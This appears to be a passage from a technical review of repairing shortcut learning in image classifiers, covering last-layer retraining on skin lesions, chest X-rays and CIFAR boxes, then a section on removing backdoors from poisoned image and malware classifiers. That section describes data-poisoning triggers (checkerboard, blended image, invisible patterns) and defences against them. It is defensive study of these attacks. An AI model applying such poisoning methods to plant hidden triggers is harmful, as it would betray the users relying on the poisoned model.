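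After the repair, the network recognised 85.8% of the 479 cancers without a patch and 98.6% with one, a difference of about 61 lesions. A classifier that ignored patches would score about the same on both, so the repaired network evidently still responds to them, and they now make it more likely to predict "malignant".

The retraining set may have caused this. Its pasted patches were all beside malignant lesions, while its genuine patches were all beside benign ones. The classifier could therefore have learned to use hard edges or mismatched lighting around the pasted patches as a new shortcut. The test set has the same flaw, so the accuracies of 98.6% and 95.8% may both be too high. Pasting patches into benign pictures as well would have removed this clue.

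### Weights and activation maps

Le and colleagues also found that DFR had set an average of 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, leaving about 80 of 2,048 neurons in use, compared with 65% set to zero on Waterbirds. They interpret the zeros as irrelevant features that DFR had found and switched off. But an L1 penalty also tends to drop neurons that duplicate others, and the number of zeros depends on the strength of the penalty.

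They then drew class activation maps, which show how much each region of a picture contributes to the score. For three benign lesions with patches, the maps shifted towards the lesion after retraining. In two of them, the patch still contributed, but less than the lesion.

Maps of individual neurons suggested three kinds:

- **Spurious-only neurons** respond to the patch or to other irrelevant areas, such as the edge of the picture. Le and colleagues found them among the neurons whose weight DFR had set to zero.
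- **Core-only neurons** respond to the lesion even when a patch is present. Some of them had large weights after the repair.
- **Mixed neurons**, mentioned earlier, switch from the lesion to the patch when there is one. DFR kept some of these.

From the mixed neurons, they conclude that the repaired network's reasoning may still be flawed despite its better worst-group accuracy.

### Whether the mixed neurons matter

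The maps only weakly support that conclusion. Le and colleagues show one example of each kind of neuron and don't report the number of mixed neurons or their total weight. They also acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

Even accurate maps can mislead, because the last layer doesn't see where a neuron is active. If aₖ(p) is the activity of neuron k at position p, the pooling step averages it over all positions to give the feature φₖ. Ignoring the bias, the score is therefore

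score = average over p of Σₖ wₖ·aₖ(p)

and the map shows the sum at each position. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 8 on the lesion and 0 at three other positions, so its average is 2. If a patch moves all of that activity from the lesion to the patch, the average is still 2. The map looks completely different, but the score hasn't changed. Mixed neurons can also cancel one another in the weighted sum, as in the earlier example with c + s and c − s.

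A patch can also change the score without showing up as a bright spot of its own. Each position in the last map depends on a large part of the picture, so the patch can alter the activity at the lesion.

The higher accuracy on cancers with pasted patches is better evidence that the repaired network still uses patches, but it doesn't show that the mixed neurons are responsible. Accuracy alone also can't show what the features contain. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) benchmarked methods that try to separate shortcuts from medical features, and found differences between the networks' features that weren't visible in the classification scores.

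### Changing the patch and nothing else

To settle whether the repaired classifier responds to patches, one could change only the patch and measure the change in the score:

Δ = w·(φ(picture with patch) − φ(same picture without patch))

This difference includes every neuron's contribution and any cancellation between them. If Δ is close to zero for nearly all benign and malignant lesions, the mixed neurons do no harm. If it isn't, setting their weights to zero and measuring Δ again would show how much of the effect passes through them.

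The test needs images from both classes with patches pasted in, and images whose real patches have been painted over with skin. Pasting in a piece of plain skin of the same shape would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself. One could also fade in the patch, as *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* does with melanomas, to see whether the prediction changes steadily or only once the patch is clearly visible.

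*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) describes such a control for chest X-rays. The researchers swapped the letters that mark left and right between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predictions shifted with the letters, and by significantly more than when the researchers swapped random pieces of the same size.

Nauta and colleagues had already run most of the patch test in 2021 on a different classifier, an older image network called VGG16. They froze its ImageNet feature extractor and trained only the three classification layers. They then trained a second version on pictures in which a program had painted skin over every patch.

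| Test pictures | Trained on original pictures | Trained with patches painted over |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, as photographed | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with patch, as photographed | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted over | 78.8% | 99.3% |

The first classifier missed four out of five cancers when the photograph contained a coloured patch. Painting skin over the same region instead caused no comparable drop in detection, so the patch caused the misses, not the loss of the part of the picture it covered.

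The table also suggests that the lesions beside patches are unusually easy to classify. With the patches painted over, the first classifier still got 78.8% of them right, compared with 53.7% of the benign lesions that never had a patch. This could explain part of the gap between the two benign groups after DFR.

The second classifier was trained on skin images without patches, yet patches still made it miss many cancers. As with the sunglasses trigger, training on data without patches does not penalize weights that respond to them. DFR avoids this problem by including malignant lesions with patches in its training data, though pasting the patches in may itself add a clue.

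### Leaving the missing group out

Two later studies confirm that retraining without examples of the missing group is not enough. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used automatically generated descriptions to find ISIC pictures with patches, removed those pictures from the training data, and refitted a linear classifier on a frozen representation. The rate of errors that patches caused on malignant lesions fell only from 74.9% to 59.9%. The filter missed about a sixth of the pictures with patches, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

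Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, returned to the ISIC task with a method called PruSC, which needs no group labels. It groups the training pictures by their features, chooses a class-balanced subset, removes about half of the network's connections and then trains the remaining ones on that subset. The comparison uses worst-group accuracy in its usual sense:

| Method | Malignant lesions with patches in training or retraining? | Worst-group accuracy |
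|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 34.4% |
| Last layer refitted on the subset | No | 48.8% |
| PruSC | No | 75.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes, pasted | 59.0% |
| DFR | Yes, pasted | 77.7% |

The second and third rows use the same subset, so changing the whole network helped far more than changing the last layer when no cancer in the data had a patch. With pasted examples, retraining only the last layer did about as well as PruSC. So the frozen features seem adequate, and the class-balanced refit probably lacked the examples it needed to use them well.

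The DFR figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Le and colleagues probably carried it over from the 2023 result, because the figure, its average accuracy and the spread between runs all match to the decimal, even though the follow-up used a different split of the data. The original network was also much worse this time, at 34.4% instead of 64.4%, so the gap between 34.4% and 77.7% does not measure how much DFR improved a single network. The original network's worst group was now malignant lesions with patches, as expected of a network that relies on the patches.

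### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

More recent evidence comes from chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. This is dangerous because the network may miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set from the CheXpert collection in which 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 25% of those without one. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the aligned test, the diseased lungs have drains and the healthy ones don't, while the misaligned test reverses this.

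DFR was compared with recalibration, which keeps the old classifier and adjusts its scores separately for X-rays with and without a drain, to what they would be if the disease were equally common in both groups. DenseNet-121 was trained on the X-rays, while the other two networks had been pretrained on medical images and stayed frozen.

| Network | Before, aligned / misaligned | DFR, aligned / misaligned | Recalibrated, aligned / misaligned |
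|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.806 / 0.452 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 / 0.568 | 0.731 / 0.630 | 0.757 / 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 / 0.642 | 0.747 / 0.689 | 0.730 / 0.893 |

DFR doubled the DenseNet's score on the misaligned test, but the result was still no better than guessing. With the two frozen medical networks, DFR raised the misaligned score by about five points and lowered the aligned score by about 15. DFR helped much less here than it did on the bird pictures.

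The recalibrated scores suggest that the features were not the main obstacle. If the DenseNet's old scores had reflected only the drain, adjusting them within each group could not have raised the misaligned AUROC to 0.73. The old classifier was already detecting signs of the disease, and DFR failed to make good use of them. DFR's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on the misaligned test, so a noisy fit may be part of the reason. All these figures are imprecise because the test set had only 100 X-rays.

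Recalibration requires knowing at test time whether each X-ray shows a drain, so it can't simply replace DFR. It may also overcorrect. After recalibration, both medical networks did clearly better on the misaligned test than on the aligned one, which suggests that a drain now counted as evidence against the disease.

Both methods depend on correct drain labels, which are hard to get. Kina and Petersen used a program to label most of their X-rays and discarded the uncertain cases. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined five images from another large collection by eye and found drains in three that had been automatically labelled "no drain" (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*). Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes would put X-rays with drains into the groups meant to have none.

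## Images with an added box that gives away the label

Changing only the shortcut in a test is much easier when the shortcut is artificial, because a program can add, move or remove it in any picture. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a 3×3-pixel box to photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cars, cats and trucks. The box's position depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from the box alone.

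They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 47,500 pictures, with the box on 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of them, and kept 2,500 other pictures without boxes for the repair. For last-layer retraining, they trained a new last layer from random weights for 100 passes over the 2,500 pictures, with a starting learning rate of 30.

### Four versions of the test pictures

Accuracy on ordinary pictures can't show whether a network uses the box, so Lubana and colleagues tested each network in four ways. In the table, *a* is a network's accuracy on pictures without boxes.

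| Test | What the image contains | Correct answer | Score if the network ignores the box | Score if it uses only the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | The picture alone | Class of the picture | *a* | 10% |
| Correct box | The picture and its class's box | Class of the picture | *a* | 100% |
| Moved box | The picture and a box in a random position | Class of the picture | *a* | 10% |
| Replaced picture | A random picture and the original box | Class of the box | 10% | 100% |

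A high score on the replaced-picture test suggests that the network relies on the box. The new picture matches the box by chance about one time in ten, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

Lubana and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the 2,500 pictures without boxes. This network could not learn the shortcut, and it scored 47.5%, 47.4%, 47.5% and 9.7% on the four tests. The box is therefore too small to interfere with recognising the object. The control also shows that 2,500 pictures are too few to train a good classifier from scratch, which is why the original network is worth repairing.

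### What the new last layer still used

The table below gives the results with the box on 60% of the training pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the old weights and trains all layers on the 2,500 pictures. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), Lubana and colleagues' own method, also changes the whole network.

| Repair | No box | Correct box | Moved box | Replaced picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
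| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last-layer retraining, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After last-layer retraining, a correct box raised accuracy by 23.5 points and a moved box lowered it by 35. The last two tests allow a more direct measure of the box's influence. Both pair a random picture with a random box and differ only in which class counts as correct. If the ten classes and positions are equally common, picture and box agree in a tenth of the images. Excluding those images, the retrained network gave the box's class about 53% of the time and the picture's class about 30%.

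The table has no row for the network before the repair. The nearest substitute is fine-tuning with the smaller learning rate, which probably changed the network least. When the picture and the box indicated different classes, the fine-tuned network gave the box's class about 89% of the time and the picture's class about 8%. Last-layer retraining therefore seems to have reduced the reliance on the box considerably, but the retrained network still gave the box's class more often than the picture's.

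Accuracy on pictures without boxes does not show how much a network depends on the box. The network with the highest accuracy on these pictures, 75.8%, depends on the box more than any other in the table, so choosing a repair by this accuracy would have meant choosing the worst one. CBFT almost eliminates the effect of the box, but it is only 2.5 points more accurate than last-layer retraining on the same test.

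With the box on 90% of the training pictures, the results were:

| Repair | No box | Correct box | Moved box | Replaced picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| CBFT | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

Last-layer retraining has a lower replaced-picture score here than in the 60% condition, but this isn't clear progress, because the network had become worse at using both the picture and the box. Moving the box still causes a 35-point drop, the same as before. When the picture and box disagreed, the network gave the box's class about 37% of the time, the picture's class 19%, and another class the rest of the time.

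Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate worked much better in the 90% condition than in the 60% condition, with 49.6% accuracy on moved boxes instead of 23.6%. This is probably because the 60% network had already trained on 19,000 pictures without boxes and could classify such pictures fairly well, so training on 2,500 more changed it little. The 90% network had trained on only 4,750 and had more left to learn about the objects. Lubana and colleagues give a similar explanation for the case in which every training picture has a box.

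Reliance on the shortcut was even stronger on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together gave away which of the 100 classes was correct. With the box on 60% of training pictures, last-layer retraining scored 35.5% without a box and 89.0% when the picture was replaced and only the box matched the label. CBFT lowered the replaced-picture score to 14.6%, but a correct box still raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%. With the box on 90% of training pictures, CBFT's replaced-picture score was 46.0%. The paper's description of CBFT networks as completely invariant to the shortcut is therefore too strong.

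### Why CBFT changes what the network uses

CBFT builds on research into mode connectivity, which asks whether two trained networks can be joined by a path of networks that all have a low loss. The simplest path is a straight line. If θ is the list of all weights in the repaired network and θ₀ the list in the original one, the networks on the line between them have the weights

γ(t) = (1 − t)θ + tθ₀, for t from 0 to 1

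If the loss rises steeply somewhere along the line between the two networks, a barrier separates them. Unless every training picture had had a box, Lubana and colleagues found no barrier after fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, and the fine-tuned networks still relied on the box much as the original did. A large learning rate produced a barrier and a network that ignored the box, but that network did poorly on ordinary pictures because 2,500 examples were too few to relearn the task.

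They conjecture that two networks must rely on different attributes of the input if a barrier separates them even after their neurons are reordered. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that two networks without a barrier between them may still work differently.

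CBFT creates a barrier on purpose. It minimises the sum of three terms:

1. **The ordinary loss** on the 2,500 pictures without boxes.
2. **The barrier loss**, which is the average of |1 − loss of γ(t)| on the original training pictures, with t usually near ½. It pushes the loss of the in-between networks up to 1, and so moves the repaired network away from the original solution.
3. **The invariance loss**, which compares the average features of each class in the original training pictures with those in the pictures without boxes. It is the squared distance between the two averages, averaged over the classes.

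The barrier loss alone doesn't determine what the new network will use, because the network can create a barrier by treating the shortcut as evidence against its class. This happened on a Dominoes dataset, in which a picture of clothing indicated the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph. With this clue on 80% of training images and no invariance loss, accuracy was 71.3% on images without the clue and 20.1% on images with the correct clue. The invariance loss discourages this by penalizing differences between a class's average features with and without the shortcut.

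On CIFAR-10, the invariance loss accounted for much of the improvement. Without the barrier loss, accuracy on moved boxes in the 60% condition was still 69.3%, almost twice that of last-layer retraining, though a correct box still raised accuracy. The barrier loss mattered more on CIFAR-100, where removing it cut accuracy on moved boxes from 36.4% to 17.5%.

The comparison with last-layer retraining is uneven because CBFT can change every layer and also trains on the original pictures with boxes, which last-layer retraining never uses. Fine-tuning can change every layer too, but with only boxless pictures and a small or medium learning rate, the model still depended heavily on the box. Being able to change the features was evidently not enough without some information about boxes.

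### What follows from a retraining set without boxes

Using boxes never caused a mistake on the 2,500 pictures, so training on them did not push the new last layer to ignore boxes. In the sunglasses example, a new last layer was still harmless because the trigger had its own feature. In the box experiment, however, a last layer that had never been fitted on a box predicted the box's old class more than half the time when the picture showed a different class.

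The new layer can't have learned from the retraining data which position belongs to which class, so that association must have come from the frozen features. The simplest explanation is that a box in the truck position produces some of the same features as a truck. When the new layer learned to recognise trucks from those features, it also learned to respond to the box.

Retraining the last layer on pictures without boxes can leave a classifier dependent on the box, even when a last layer that ignores it exists. For example, let c be +1 for a car and −1 for a truck, and let s be +1 for the car's box, −1 for the truck's box and 0 without a box. One frozen neuron computes c and another computes c + s. On pictures without boxes, both neurons output c. A fit that starts with zero weights therefore gives them equal weights, so the score is proportional to 2c + s and still depends on the box. More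 pictures without boxes wouldn't help. If the retraining pictures instead show both boxes equally often with both classes, the loss is lowest when the second neuron has zero weight, and the classifier ignores the box.

The results therefore show that retraining the last layer on data without a shortcut can leave much of the shortcut in place. They don't show that DFR would fail. Lubana and colleagues cite DFR as the source of their last-layer method and describe such methods as using data without the spurious attribute, but DFR's balanced sets contain the attribute with every label. A classifier that relies on the attribute makes mistakes on these sets, and retraining can correct them.

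The results also do not show that the frozen features are good enough for DFR to succeed. To test this, one could add boxes in random positions to the 2,500 pictures, fit a new last layer and repeat the four tests. If accuracy with moved boxes rose to the level without boxes and the replaced-picture score fell to about 10%, the retraining data would have been the problem. If a large gap remained, either the features would be inadequate or 2,500 pictures would be too few to separate the box from the object.

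### Comparisons of the two kinds of retraining set

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to that experiment. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on a version of ImageNet in which some dog pictures had an added yellow square, then fitted a new last layer for other tasks, such as CIFAR-10. They measured how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The square still caused mistakes when the new task's training pictures had no squares. When squares appeared evenly across the classes, retraining only the last layer didn't completely remove the effect, but fine-tuning the whole network on the same pictures did.

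So breaking the link between shortcut and label doesn't guarantee that a new last layer will be free of the shortcut. But the measure counts any new mistake, so a square that disrupts the features in general would raise it even if the new layer didn't associate the square with any class.

Salman and colleagues' experiment with faces tests an association more cleanly. The original network learned to tell old from young using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then refitted the last layer on women alone, half of them old, and the classifier was still more likely to call men old. A bias also remained when they refitted the layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age.

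The choice of fine-tuning data does more to reduce bias when the whole network is retrained. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained all layers on new sets of celebrity portraits. In one case, shifting the gender balance among portraits with a given attribute from 20% to 30% cut the inherited bias almost in half with no loss of performance. They attribute the more pessimistic results of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also found biases that survived fine-tuning of the whole network on data without the shortcut.

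Evidence from ordinary photographs fits the pattern but is less direct. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts ImageNet pictures by how strongly a misleading cue appears in them, then tunes the last layer on the 100 pictures per class in which the cue is weakest. This reduced the accuracy gap between pictures with and without the cue by only 10 to 20%. The method starts from the old last-layer weights, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Kirichenko and colleagues broke the link between object and background by refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds, but the two studies use different measures, so their gains can't be compared directly.

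Retraining does even worse when the shortcut matches the label in every retraining picture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested DFR on Waterbirds with and without the mismatched pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% with them and 15.1% without. Standard training on the same matching pictures reached 33.4%. The retraining data probably caused most of the failure, because DFR had worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues when only the extractor lacked mismatched pictures.

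When no natural examples break the link between the shortcut and the label, it may be possible to make some. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small detector on 287 labelled pictures to separate birds from backgrounds, then pasted the birds onto other backgrounds. A whole network trained on the new pictures reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92% without any original mismatched pictures.

Retraining the last layer on examples that break the link between shortcut and label can still fail if the frozen features are inadequate. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) tried last-layer retraining on sets with different shares of such examples and found it insufficient when the original training data was highly biased, so its method tunes the whole network instead. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give a possible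 reason. They blended handwritten digits into the corners of CIFAR-10 pictures, either matched to the class or chosen at random, and trained different parts of a network on the two versions. Early layers contributed to the drop in accuracy mostly by encoding the digit, and later layers mostly by losing features of the object. No single part accounted for the whole drop, and the pattern varied between datasets and network types. Training on randomly chosen digits can teach a new last layer to ignore the digit, but it can't restore object features that the frozen layers have lost.

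## Poisoned image classifiers: backdoors at high and low poisoning rates

People who try to remove a backdoor usually have ordinary pictures without the clue that the network should ignore, which is the kind of data that failed in the box experiment. They don't know what the trigger looks like, so they can't paste it into pictures of other classes the way Le and colleagues pasted the coloured patches. Last-layer retraining has still removed some backdoors under these conditions. Its success seems to depend heavily on how many training pictures the attacker altered.

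### Fine-pruning and fine-tuning

The early defences changed more than the last layer. In 2018, Liu and colleagues confirmed that triggers activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, and proposed deleting those neurons. The defender runs clean data through the network, measures the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes the neurons one by one, least active first, until clean accuracy drops too far. In the sunglasses example, this would delete the trigger feature t.

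Pruning that lowered clean accuracy by no more than four percentage points cut the success rate of the sunglasses attack from 99% to 0%. It was less effective against a noise pattern added to spoken digits (77% to 13%) and a Post-it note stuck on traffic signs (98% to 35%). The attacks' success rates fell sharply only after 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, though clean accuracy had barely changed by then.

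Pruning fails when triggered and clean inputs activate the same neurons, and fine-tuning alone had barely weakened the traffic-sign attack. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. In the best cases, it reduced attack success to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

Four years later, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that pruning was unnecessary, though their results support a narrower claim than the title. They first tested feature extractors that people download and build their own classifiers on. The attack, BadEncoder, makes an extractor give triggered pictures nearly the same features as a picture of the attacker's choice. When they froze an extractor trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new classifier on clean pictures from another dataset, STL10,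 the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after one pass of tuning the whole network.

The classifier in this test was new, so the backdoor must have survived in the frozen features, as in the earlier example of a trigger that lands among clean examples. Even the curved boundaries of this classifier, a small network with several layers, didn't remove the backdoor. However, the attack doesn't always carry over. With an extractor trained on STL10, fitting only a new classifier on CIFAR-10 left an attack success rate of 0.2%.

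Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly at removing backdoors from complete classifiers. After 100 passes over clean CIFAR-10 data, one attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time. Sha and colleagues reduced this to about 8% with "super-fine-tuning", which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, and clean accuracy stayed at about 94%. But they used the whole clean training set, which few defenders have. With a tenth of that data and the same settings, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time.

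The repaired networks also kept some trace of the backdoor. When Sha and colleagues trained one of them on poisoned data again, the attack's success rate was back above 90% within two passes through the data, while a network that had never had the backdoor took seven.

### Four attacks at different poisoning rates

All these tests used a lot of poison. Sha and colleagues altered 10% of the training data, and Liu and colleagues between about a tenth and a half. In 2023, Min and colleagues tried rates from 20% down to 0.5%. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and held back 2% of the training pictures, 1,000 in all, as clean data for the repair. They used four attacks, all with the same target class:

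- **BadNet** puts a small checkerboard in the lower right corner of the picture.
- **Blended** lays a faint image of Hello Kitty over the whole picture.
- **SSBA** adds an invisible pattern that differs from one picture to the next.
- **Label-Consistent** adds its trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct.

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, last-layer retraining cut the success rate of every attack to below 5% and cost at most 2.5 points of clean accuracy. It even did better on both measures than fine-tuning the whole network. At the two lowest rates, it did nothing useful:

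| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNet | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Label-Consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Label-Consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 89.9% | 90.9% |

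Clean accuracy averaged 94.7% before the repair and 94.4% after, so someone checking only clean accuracy could hardly have told whether the backdoor was gone. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with two larger networks, and with a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the repair failed against the first three attacks but worked against Label-Consistent. This may be because the share of poison within the target class matters more than its share of all the data. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so an attacker who alters 10% of the pictures and relabels them as the target class adds about as many triggered pictures to that class as it has genuine ones. About half of the class then carries the trigger, compared with a third at a rate of 5%, 9% at 1% and 5% at 0.5%. Label-Consistent alters pictures that are already in the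 target class, so it reaches one half at a rate of 5%. For all four attacks, the repair started to work when about half the target class carried the trigger, but with so few rates tested, this could be a coincidence.

### Do triggered and clean features overlap?

Min and colleagues attribute the failure to where triggered pictures fall in the feature space. In their two-dimensional maps for the Blended attack, triggered pictures form a separate cluster from the target class's clean pictures at a poisoning rate of 10%, but mix with them at 1%. If the overlap at 1% exists in the full feature space, a last layer that recognises the target class will also assign triggered pictures to that class.

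This explains the failure at low rates better than the success at high rates. A separate cluster lets a last layer treat triggered pictures differently, but, as in the sunglasses example, nothing in the clean data trains it to. So at 10%, something about the clean pictures or the fitting procedure must also have weakened the link between the trigger and the target class, but Min and colleagues don't identify what.

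The backdoor may have survived at low poisoning rates because retraining barely changed the last layer's weights, rather than because the features overlapped. The poisoned networks already classified about 95% of new clean pictures correctly, so the 1,000 repair pictures provided little training signal to change those weights. Fitting a new last layer from scratch on the same frozen features would test this explanation, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

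### Moving the features

Some of the other tuning experiments are similar to that test. Each row below gives averages over the same eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate as before.

| Repair | Last layer reset to random weights? | Layers tuned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Last layer | 90.9% | 94.4% |
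| Fine-tuning | No | All | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuning after a reset | Yes | All | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Frozen random last layer | Yes | All except the last | 15.1% | 91.8% |

(The text of the paper gives larger improvements from the two resets, 77.7 and 35.6 points. The table gives 75.8 points for the frozen random layer compared with last-layer retraining, and 21.8 for the other reset compared with ordinary fine-tuning.)

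The repairs in the last two rows both discard the old last layer, including its link between the trigger and the target class. When the new last layer could adapt to the existing features, attacks still succeeded more than half the time. When it was frozen at random weights, the extractor had to move the features of every class to fit them, and the success rate fell to 15.1%. The old features were apparently enough to rebuild the backdoor from clean data alone, so training a new last layer on frozen features would probably have failed too, at least against some of these attacks.

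Min and colleagues report that tuning the feature extractor with the old last layer didn't change the features enough. This makes sense because the old last layer already fits the old features, so training on clean images would change them little.

The maps also fit this account. For the Blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate, the triggered images still lay among the target class after ordinary fine-tuning (82% attack success) and after fine-tuning with a reset (61%). With the frozen random layer, they separated from the target class, and attack success was 8.5%. But these maps cover only one attack and one poisoning rate.

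Freezing a random last layer does not reliably remove backdoors. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points, and the Label-Consistent attack still succeeded 65% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate. Min and colleagues also tested 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on traffic signs. The attacks succeeded 43.9% of the time on average with the frozen layer, and 67.0% after fine-tuning with a reset. With both methods, the attacks grew stronger again as tuning continued, so the networks seem to have gradually recovered the backdoor from clean data.

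### Feature shift tuning

To move the features without giving up as much clean accuracy, Min and colleagues proposed feature shift tuning (FST). It tunes the whole network but pushes the last layer away from its old weights. If θ stands for the weights of the extractor, w for those of the last layer and w_old for the last layer's weights before the repair, FST minimises

average loss on clean data + α·(w·w_old), with the length of w fixed at the length of w_old

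The product w·w_old is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point the opposite way. Without the fixed length, the network could lower this term without limit by making w longer and longer. The number α sets how strongly FST pushes the weights away, and was 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The procedure is:

1. Reset the last layer to random weights and keep the extractor's weights.
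2. Take a small batch of clean pictures and compute the loss.
3. Update θ using the gradient of the loss, and w using the gradient of the loss plus α·w_old.
4. Rescale w to the length of w_old.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten passes over the clean pictures.

In the sunglasses example, the old last layer had a weight of 1 on the core feature c and 5 on the trigger feature t. The dot product of new weights (a, b) with the old weights is a + 5b, so the extra term lowers b more than a, even though t is always 0 in clean data. With the features frozen and α = 0.2, the minimum is near a = 0.7 and b = −5.05. The new layer still classifies clean pictures correctly, and it gives a triggered picture of the other class a score of about −5.7, so the attack fails.

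As a side effect, a real member of the attacker's class who wears the sunglasses now scores about −4.4, so the classifier gets that picture wrong. The trigger now counts against the attacker's class instead of having no effect. This might not happen in a real network, because the full method also changes the extractor, but the attack success rate doesn't measure this effect.

On the eight combinations in the table above, FST reduced the average attack success rate to 0.4%, with a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Min and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.5% over a wider set of 19 combinations with seven attacks. One of those attacks was designed to keep triggered and clean features close together, and FST cut its success rate from 83.0% to 1.4%. On traffic signs, the average attack success rate after FST was 0.4%.

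FST reduced clean accuracy more in larger pretrained networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy from 85.2% to 79.7%, and the drop on CIFAR-100 was similar. On both datasets, fine-tuning after a reset, without the extra term, removed nearly as much of the backdoor. The result also depends on which layers are treated as the classifier. VGG-19, an older image network, ends in several linear layers, and FST failed when Min and colleagues applied the term only to the last one. Applying it to all of them reduced the average attack success rate to 6.2%.

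### The same repair on malware classifiers

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) applied last-layer retraining and the other repairs to networks that judge whether a program is harmful from a list of its properties. The attacker wants these networks to classify malware containing the trigger as harmless. The researchers set aside 10% of the training data for the repair, compared with the 2% used on CIFAR-10.

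One of the two tests used Android apps from the AndroZoo collection, with a trigger that protects a single malware family. The table gives attack success rates.

| Poisoning rate | Before | Last-layer retraining | Frozen random last layer | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 70.4% | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
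| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 56.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Last-layer retraining failed at every rate tested, and at the lowest rate it made the attack more successful. The highest rate was 5%, so we can't tell whether retraining would work with more poison. About 90% of the apps are harmless, so even at 5% only about one in 18 of the apps labelled harmless would have carried the trigger. The same proportion within one CIFAR-10 class corresponds to a poisoning rate between 0.5% and 1%, where retraining also failed.

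FST worked at poisoning rates of 2% and 5% but not at the two lower rates, which is much worse than its results on images. The frozen random layer did well at 2% and poorly at 5%, so a good result at one rate does not guarantee a good result at another.

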